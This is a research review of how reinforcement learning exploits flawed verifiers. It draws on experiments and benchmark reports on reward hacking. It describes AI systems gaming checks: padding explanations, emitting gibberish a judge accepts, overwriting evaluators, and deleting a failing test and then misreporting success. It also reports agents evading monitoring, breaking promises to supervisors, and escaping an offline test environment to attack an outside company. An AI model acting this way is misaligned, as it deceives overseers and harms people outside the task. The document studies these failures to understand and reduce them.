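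These studies also used penalties of different strengths. Kruszewski and colleagues set β to 0.1, Li and colleagues to 0.01, and Yue and colleagues to 0.001. A very weak penalty might fail to preserve variety, but that wouldn't explain why variety was sometimes lower with the penalty than without it. For now, the ordinary KL penalty seems an unreliable way to keep a policy's answers varied, even though it would do so perfectly in the ideal case.

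### Qualities that the check ignores

A verifier that checks only the final answer also ignores how the rest of the response is written. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the underlying model's multilingual training data.

At the ideal optimum, a policy would mix languages exactly as often as the reference policy did in its accepted responses, so a KL penalty toward a fixed reference should discourage any further drift. But R1-Zero's penalty was weak, and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference policy, so any change in style soon became part of the new reference. R1-Zero therefore doesn't show what happens without a penalty, or whether a stronger penalty toward a fixed reference would have kept the reasoning readable.

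For the full R1 model, DeepSeek instead changed the reward by adding a bonus equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The bonus made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. It also turned the pass-or-fail reward into a graded score. With β at 0.001, the formula for π\* multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000 for each extra percentage point of target-language words. Taken at face value, the formula would strongly favor a wrong solution that was accepted and written entirely in English over a correct one with a few words of Chinese.

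## When does training exploit a verifier's mistakes?

At the ideal optimum, a pass/fail reward leaves the hacked share on each prompt the same as under the reference policy. Real training takes many small gradient steps, which can raise or lower the hacked share and may not approach that optimum.

### Why gradient steps can favor errors

In a simple example, a policy has only three possible responses to a prompt: a correct response, an accepted error and a response that the verifier rejects. The policy has one adjustable number for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. A gradient step raises the number for each passing response in proportion to its current probability. The more common passing response therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn a reward of 1.

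Suppose this policy starts with 20% correct responses and 5% accepted errors, as in the previous section's worked example. If it follows the gradient without a KL penalty until 90% of its responses pass, the hacked share drops from 20% to about 6%. If it instead starts with 5% correct responses and 20% accepted errors, correctness rises to about 7% and then falls, reaching 2.3% when 98.5% of responses pass, even though the reward rises the whole time. So gradient training can cause overoptimization on a single prompt even with a pass/fail reward.

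The three-response policy is an example from Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, who develop a more general theory. They treat training as a smooth movement along the exact gradient of the reward. They also assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response. If p is the fraction of responses that pass and q is the hacked share, the fraction of correct responses is p(1 − q). Correctness falls while the reward rises exactly when

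p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

where a dot marks a rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors displace correct responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass. For instance, with a pass rate of 80% and a hacked share of 25%, one more point of pass rate adds 0.75 points of correctness. That gain disappears if the hacked share rises by more than about 0.94 points in the same period.

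To find out when the hacked share rises, Moya and colleagues track its log-odds, z = log( q/(1 − q) ), which always move in the same direction as q. They sort responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the log of the group's total probability, or roughly the change in parameters that makes the group more common fastest. Then

ż = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

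The term containing q is the hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder toward them as they become more common.

The other term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose correct responses tend to be more neatly formatted than rejected ones, and accepted errors are neater still. A policy that learned to format its answers neatly would then drift toward the errors. When leakage is negative, it counteracts the hack bias.

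In the three-response policy, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so errors' share of accepted responses, the hacked share, grows only if it is already above half. Moya and colleagues also simulated a policy whose responses share parameters. There the leakage was again −1 at the start but the hack bias was 4q, which lowered the threshold to a quarter. Correctness rose throughout when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and only fell when it started at 50%.

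They then kept the hacked share at 30% and the pass rate at two thirds, and changed only how the parameters affected the rejected responses. Depending on the change, correctness began to fall early, began to fall later or never fell. Knowing exactly how many errors the verifier accepts at the start therefore isn't enough to predict whether training will make them more common.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Moya and colleagues gave the small open model Qwen2-0.5B a table of rules for replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits. The correct answer has 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also included a hint with the first ten digits wrong and the last two right, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers, so copying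 was already common when reinforcement learning began.

After 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% of responses were correct, down from 30.5%. Correctness fell in all five runs. Before GRPO, incorrect responses already made up 56% of those the verifier accepted, and 61% in a second version of the experiment. The result therefore shows that a hack can take over when it is already common, but doesn't show that a rare one would.

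### Errors that many prompts share

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how this affects training when a verifier accepts some wrong answers. Their model had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by writing two digits, so they could calculate the probability of every possible response at every step. The verifier always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

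Before reinforcement learning, the hacked share averaged 12.8%. When the verifier accepted a different error on each problem, training reduced the average to 2.5%. When it accepted the same error on all 64 problems, the average rose to 16.0%, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The ten runs behind that 16.0% ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median run ended slightly below its starting level. The effect was much clearer with triple the learning rate, or with GRPO on sampled responses instead of exact gradients. In each case, accepting the same error on every problem raised the hacked share by at least 60 points.

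Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts the answer 47 on some problems. Training on those problems makes 47 more likely on other problems too, while training on problems where 47 is rejected makes it less likely everywhere, because the update compares each response's reward with the average for its problem. As a rough rule, the error spreads if the share of its total probability that falls on prompts where it is accepted is higher than the policy's current pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the same error could spread early and shrink later.

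This rule describes only one of several ways prompts affect each other, and Li and colleagues found that the others were about as large. But when they trained a separate copy of the model for each problem, the number of problems with the same accepted error made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the shared parameters were responsible for its effect.

A KL penalty made results worse when each problem had its own error. At β = 0.3, the hacked share stayed at its starting level, as the theory of the ideal optimum predicts, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training without the penalty removed errors, and the penalty prevented this. The same penalty could help where training would otherwise spread an error.

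The experiment also bears on which errors a developer should fix. Li and colleagues started from a model that had learned one error common to all the problems and a different one for each problem. Fixing the verifier for either kind removes 64 pairs in which a problem is matched with an accepted wrong answer, so the two fixes are equal by error count. Removing the common error led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the 64 separate ones led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's score was at least 97.3% every time, so the reward would not have shown that anything was wrong.

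These numbers come from a tiny model with errors that the researchers planted. At the highest learning rates, even the separate errors spread. In a full-sized language model, a common error is more likely to be a habit, such as skipping a step, than one identical string. Nobody has measured how much such habits overlap with a real verifier's mistakes.

### Random and systematic errors

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much a verifier's errors matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, each checked by three tests. They added noise by reversing, with probability p, every test result for the whole group of responses to a prompt, with a new random draw each time the prompt came up. Without noise, the policy scored 0.890 on held-out problems, where passing every test scores 1. The average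 score stayed within 0.01 of that with up to 20% noise and was 0.02 lower at 30%, though the data are compatible with somewhat larger losses, of about 0.03 at 20% noise. At 40% noise and above, the score fell substantially.

GRPO's arithmetic explains most of this tolerance. Reversing all the scores in a group flips the sign of every response's weight, so if this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 30% noise, the average update has the correct direction and 40% of its original size. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives a more general factor for noise that depends only on whether a response is correct: 1 minus the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong responses, minus the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Learning should slow as this factor shrinks and reverse only when it becomes negative.

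Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) reach a much less reassuring conclusion in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* about errors that depend on what a response contains. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which the models initially got right about 20% of the time. In one set of runs, the verifier also accepted any response containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

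The two rewarded words had different effects on the solutions. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of an otherwise normal solution, while a policy rewarded for "python" wrote a program for the sum, which it could not run, and then made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases and found that the result depended largely on how often the model used the phrase before training and on what they call the conditional advantage. This is how much better or worse than average the responses containing the phrase are, according to the true reward. Common phrases led to collapse if they appeared in poor responses and to a plateau if they appeared in good ones. Rare phrases found in poor responses died out because the policy moved away from them before it could exploit them.

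A verifier with a lower overall error rate can produce worse training results. One verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and training leveled off early. A stricter verifier accepted close answers on only one side of the correct one. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, probably because a one-sided allowance teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

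Wrongly rejecting correct responses did less harm in these experiments, even when the mistakes were systematic. When one verifier rejected every answer in English, training started slowly but recovered because a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model instead filled its responses with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them. Moya and colleagues assume that verifiers never reject a correct response, so their analysis leaves out what may be the less harmful kind of systematic error. But if a verifier rejected every answer to an entire class of problems, the policy would learn nothing from them.

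The two papers are compatible because they study different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew their noise at random each time, so the policy couldn't learn to trigger it, whereas it can learn to exploit a verifier that always accepts "python". Egashira and colleagues also found that moderate random noise only slowed training in their experiments, and Plesner and colleagues say their own results don't establish robustness to persistent biases. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

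Plesner and colleagues encountered the more dangerous kind of error when they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This looks like overoptimization, although they ran each judge only once and didn't identify an exploit.

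Random noise can also do harm. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's peak score fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 when Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual responses or individual tests, compared with 0.01 when they reversed them for whole groups. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, close to its 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so a tolerance measured on one model may not apply to another.

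### Comparing the proxy with an exact true reward

Few experiments can compare the proxy with the true reward for every response during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate both. Each request has ten features, and a set of access rules allows or blocks it. The model has to explain the decision by citing the relevant features. A program finds every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation includes the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

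The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact reward and against seven degraded versions of it. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.667, 0.639 |
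| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | Misreads citations at random | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | Misreads citations at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | Misreads citations at random | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
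| Language-model judge | May misread which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant ones never lowers the score. The policy learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when three were enough. In the first of the two runs, the proxy ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier works differently, but it can't penalize padding either, and the policy exploited it in the same way.

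The outcome-only verifier failed even though the model didn't exploit it. It checks whether the model correctly says "allow" or "block", which the model nearly always did. All the responses in a group then earned the same score, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The verifier is perfectly accurate about the decision, but the developers wanted better explanations, and its scores provided almost no signal for improving them.

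The verifier with outdated rules and the one with coarse categories did little or no harm, even though both often gave the wrong score. They still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and training that subtracts the group average depends mostly on the ranking.

The language-model judge was harmless for much the same reason. Its run ended at 0.865, close to the exact reward's average of 0.871, and in a separate test it had preferred the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time. But this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, a task where mistakes are much less likely than in judging whether an essay is insightful.

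Random noise did more damage here than the results of Plesner and colleagues suggest. One reason may be that the noise affected each of the ten features separately. When each feature has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of responses contain at least one misreading, which scrambles the rankings within a group. By contrast, reversing a whole group at once changes only the sign of the reward differences between its responses.

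Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict damage before training. They measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. Ranking errors predicted damage fairly well once the researchers accounted for steps that produced no update. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high caused 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. The researchers fitted this relationship after seeing their first results, so the replication is a better test of it.

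For the replication, the researchers rebuilt the training code and varied the model, the numerical precision and other settings. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten runs, clearly in seven. Overly generous verifiers again did more damage. But the sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Better preparation before reinforcement learning increased one model's loss of true reward from 0.017 to 0.087, so a more competent policy may be better at exploiting the same flaw. The results are a reasonable guide to which verifiers are dangerous, but they don't reliably predict how much those verifiers will lower the true reward.

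### Whether restraint or audits can reduce accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot guarantee that a developer who has only the verifier will notice training exploiting its mistakes, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict and update. The verifier could give the same verdicts whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong. Training would proceed identically in both cases and leave identical records, so an alarm that relies on the record alone would go off in both or in neither.

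Knowing that some accepted responses are errors isn't enough to correct training, because the record doesn't show which ones they are. The record would be the same if every correct accepted response were an error and every error were correct. An adjustment to training that reduces errors in one case would reduce correct responses in the other, so no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct responses.

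This result covers a KL penalty because the penalty depends on the policy and the reference, not on which accepted responses are correct. The penalty does limit how much can change. If training starts at the reference policy with a pass rate of p₀ and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, and the probability of an accepted error can't change by more than the square root of half that divergence. If p₀ is 25%, guaranteeing a change of less than 10 percentage points through these bounds would take a β of about 38. The probability of a correct response would then be limited to the same change, so the policy could hardly improve.

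Gradient regularization, which penalizes large policy gradients, can't provide the guarantee either. If a verifier accepts every response, the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong. In one of the simulations by Moya and colleagues, accepted errors became more common both with and without gradient regularization.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every case, though a KL penalty or gradient regularization may well reduce errors on particular tasks. Developers also usually know something about the task that isn't in the verdicts. For example, anyone who read a few responses from the "python" experiment would see that the program's output was invented. But to be sure of removing errors without losing correct responses, a developer needs some information about correctness from outside the verifier.

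Knowing whether even a few accepted responses are really correct can help a lot. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of them for correctness and using the results to estimate which change in the parameters would make accepted errors more common. They remove the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate, then push each update in the direction opposite to what remains.

In the digit-replacement task, auditing a quarter of accepted responses, or about 72 per run, produced a policy that was correct 95.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for GRPO alone. Auditing all of them took about 293 audits and reached 97.2%. A version without the pass-rate step learned more slowly but ended up about as good. The audits in this experiment were always right, and every accepted response had a chance of being audited. Audits that missed the same errors as the verifier would be much less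 useful.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach, using a correct verifier on some training steps and the flawed one on the rest. Where training had leveled off early, using the correct verifier on one step in ten mostly solved the problem. The policies usually kept the habit that the flawed verifier rewarded but learned to combine it with correct work. Where training had collapsed, using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

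## How often are verifiers exploited in practice?

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the verifier errors in the experiments above. Verifiers used in practice also have errors, and policies exploit these errors at very different rates. A program that compares a number with an answer key is hard to cheat, but some language-model judges, and some tests that the policy could edit, have ended up rewarding almost nothing but cheating.

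The published figures measure different things. Some are the share of accepted responses in a fixed collection that are wrong. Others are counts of the tasks for which a thorough search finds a wrong response that passes, or of the responses in which a policy cheats. A test suite with gaps on a quarter of its tasks could still do little harm in training if the policy seldom found those gaps.

### Mathematics

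Formal proof, as in Lean, is the strictest check, and a policy is unlikely to pass it with a faulty argument. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author intended. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that lists 4,833 faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove. The audit counts faults in benchmarks and doesn't measure how often a policy exploits them in training.

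Most training in mathematics relies on answer matching instead. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular matching programs on responses to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, which closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, so hacks made up less than 1% of them.

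This is roughly what one would expect, because a wrong response passes only if its final answer looks like the right one, and a policy that can produce such an answer has usually solved the problem or guessed well. Even a real bug may not help it much. Gupta and Joshi mention a matching program that accepts answers off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more, but a policy would already have to be very close to the correct answer to benefit.

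This strictness makes the programs reject many correct answers. A program may reject "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours". The programs recognized 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on one of the harder datasets and less than 60% on general science questions. Wrong rejections become more common as models improve, because the questions that only a strong model can solve tend to have answers that are harder to match.

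Rejecting correct responses can also make the trained model perform worse. In an audit led by Xu, which Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Fixing these errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck every answer the matching program rejected, so that correct answers would not be lost. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the matching program alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

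They then fine-tuned the small judge to verify answers, which improved its performance on the fixed collection. Among answers the matching program had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it identified rose from 49% to 62%. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy did worse with the fine-tuned judge than with the original, peaking at 55.6. After about 450 steps, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses, because the policy had learned to write single symbols and gibberish that the judge marked as correct. With the matching program alone, the reward stayed in line with GPT-4o's verdicts.

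The matching program doesn't prevent exploitation in the combined design, because it sends every response it rejects to the judge, including nonsense. Testing on the fixed collection didn't reveal this weakness, because the collection contained real attempts at the problems. Overoptimization can therefore return once a learned model helps decide whether a response is correct, even on math problems that all have answer keys.

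How easily a verifier can be exploited seems to depend on whether it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with empty and garbled answers. Those that reason first were easy to fool, in up to 77.9% of cases for the simplest patterns. Verifiers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a training run that used one showed no hacking. Verdict-only judges also usually produced better policies in the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, though the two results may have different causes.

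Other judges have failed more completely. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that overrated stock opening phrases. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of one such phrase. In another experiment, on a standard set of mathematics problems, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a policy finds an exploit like this may depend partly on chance.

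### Inductive reasoning and code

A checking program can work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied logic puzzles in which the model is supposed to find a general rule for how a set of examples is labeled. The checker tests only whether the answer gives each example the right label, so a plain list of labels also passes. According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained with verifiable rewards gave such lists instead of rules, one of them on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

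Helff and colleagues also trained a policy against this checker. The proxy and the true reward began to separate at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The true reward leveled off but did not fall, so the harm was wasted training.

Tests for code have the same weakness, as Lambert's Fibonacci example showed. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejected. Inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the thorough tests had errors too.

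Such leaks don't always damage the policy. Zhang (2026), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, found that leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. One possible reason is that incorrect programs that pass a small set of tests are wrong in many different ways, and varied errors spread less easily than a common one, as in the multiplication experiments.

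Larger programming tasks leave more room for gaps in the tests. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model repairs real faults in open-source software, and each project's own tests decide whether the repair works. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Rajan (2026) found incorrect patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks. Gupta and Joshi add that this figure comes from a sample of the tasks and an attacker that could try repeatedly. With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded on 18.4%. On R2E-Gym, another collection of software tasks, it found an incorrect patch that passed on at least 25%.

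The 28.5% is therefore the share of tasks where a persistent search found a gap, and a better attacker might find more. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary policy submits such a patch. That could be far less often, although reinforcement learning is itself a persistent search for responses that pass. The tests were also hard to repair. When language models wrote new ones, 61.9% were defective and wrongly rejected even the reference solution.

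Hacking can become nearly universal when the policy can change the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave policies access to the code that scored them. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking took hold in two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone, and in two of six where supervised fine-tuning had first primed the model. It peaked at 80 to 90% of responses. The true reward stalled in the first group and collapsed in the second. In a similar experiment led by Wu, a small model's first attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and became rarer, but later attempts succeeded. Hacking then reached 99.9% of responses, and only 1.2% of answers were correct.

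But in most of the cases in *Countdown-Code*, hacking never became common. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to exploit coding tasks. The researchers varied the kinds of exploit, the number of attempts and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. Training can't reinforce an exploit that a model never tries, and stronger models probably try more of them, so the result may be a poor guide to larger training runs.

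### Agents that use tools

An agent acts through tools such as a calendar or a computer terminal, so its verifier has to judge a series of actions. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with email, contacts, shopping and other apps. The agent can look things up freely, but the verifier compares every action that changes something with a human-written list for that scenario, and also checks the order and timing of actions.

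The verifier checks fields such as an ID number by exact matching, but a message can be worded in many acceptable ways, so a language model judges it against written criteria. The policy could exploit this judge. Froger and colleagues add further checks against hacking at this step, and the exact checks limit how much a persuasive message can achieve, because the agent still has to take every required action.

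They compared this verifier with a language model that judged whole runs by itself, using 450 runs that people had labeled:

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Accepted runs that were successful | Successful runs it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks plus language model | 98% | 99% | 95% |

A policy trained against the language model alone might start with a hacked share of about 47%, compared with 1% for the combined verifier, and errors that are common at the start are more likely to dominate later. But the 99% comes from a fixed set of runs, and the small judge in the mathematics experiment also did well on a fixed set before training exposed its weakness.

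Other studies measure how often trained models cheat when a task offers a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks in which they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from stray information or tamper with the functions that evaluated their work. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. This comparison is some of the better evidence that such reinforcement learning encourages cheating, although it covers only one pair of models. Making the environments harder to exploit lowered the rates.

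Similar behavior appears in ordinary use, where no verifier rewards it. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests. Training against tests could well teach this behavior, but the study measured how common it is and didn't trace its cause.

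The most serious known case happened during an evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A better answer matcher would not have prevented this, because the weakness was in the system around the scorer.

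### Reward-seeking after capabilities training

Counting exploits misses models that would cheat under other circumstances. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the scoring process rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behavior scores well.

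A model that pursues the score behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' intentions whenever the score rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a scoring process that favored a compact Python notation and users who preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used the compact notation much more than the second, the model was following the scoring process over the user. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, since a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test.

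They applied this method to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the scoring process more than earlier ones. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little over training. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the scoring process specifically, rather than to authority in general.

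Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Documents: scoring rewards finishing the task | Documents: scoring rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it had any documents, so this was its default behavior. It stopped when it came to believe that honesty earned the reward. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest.

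The method also passed a check using a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained to hack its rewards. On one measure of coding style, the gap in favor of the scoring process was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the hacking version. A second hacking model, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less deeply, changed much less.

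On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions studied mentioned the scoring process in about 30% of their written reasoning and took actions aimed at it in about 40% of runs. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, a stray block of text indicated that even numbers would score higher, and the model answered with an even one. Models from other developers show related signs. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the scoring process in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

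These results pose a problem for the claim that a good verifier makes regularization unnecessary. If a verifier is accurate, a reward-seeking policy gets full reward by doing the task properly, so training doesn't discourage reward-seeking. The policy may then behave differently on tasks where the scoring is worse or absent. But the upward trend comes from a single training run, and its strength varied between evaluations. It can't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the change, and since the run had no safety training, the figures don't describe the o3 model that OpenAI released.

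### Whether the newest models cheat less

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). By December, however, journalists, including Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, were reporting that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

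The security company Gray Swan had published similar results a few days earlier in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that Faisal reports.

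| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results are compatible with the British ones, because even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 90% chance of cheating at least once in 300 independent runs. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

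The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test. Both models faced the same scenarios, so better checks in the test can't explain the drop. Better checks during training might, because a model that was rarely rewarded for cheating would have had less chance to learn to cheat. But Gray Swan doesn't give a cause, and its test can't distinguish this explanation from others.

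Training aimed at the model's behavior is another plausible cause. OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. If cheating responds similarly, this kind of training could reduce it without changing the verifiers for mathematics or code. It would still change the reward, but it would target conduct in general and leave the gaps in particular checks open.

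According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. In October it presented work on teaching such models how to behave, which MediaPost covered in *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026). Inoculation prompting, an older technique, uses training prompts that say the exploit is allowed, so using it no longer violates instructions. Højmark and colleagues say this can partly prevent hacking from spreading into wider misbehavior. It doesn't stop the policy from using the exploit in training, so it wouldn't by itself explain a lower rate of cheating.

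There is less evidence that restraining the optimizer made the difference. Z.ai and Moonshot trained earlier models without a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists their models among the worst performers. This doesn't establish that the penalty reduces cheating, because the models also differ in size, verifiers and safety training, and a comparison would require knowing which penalties OpenAI and Anthropic used. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty and measure cheating in each case.

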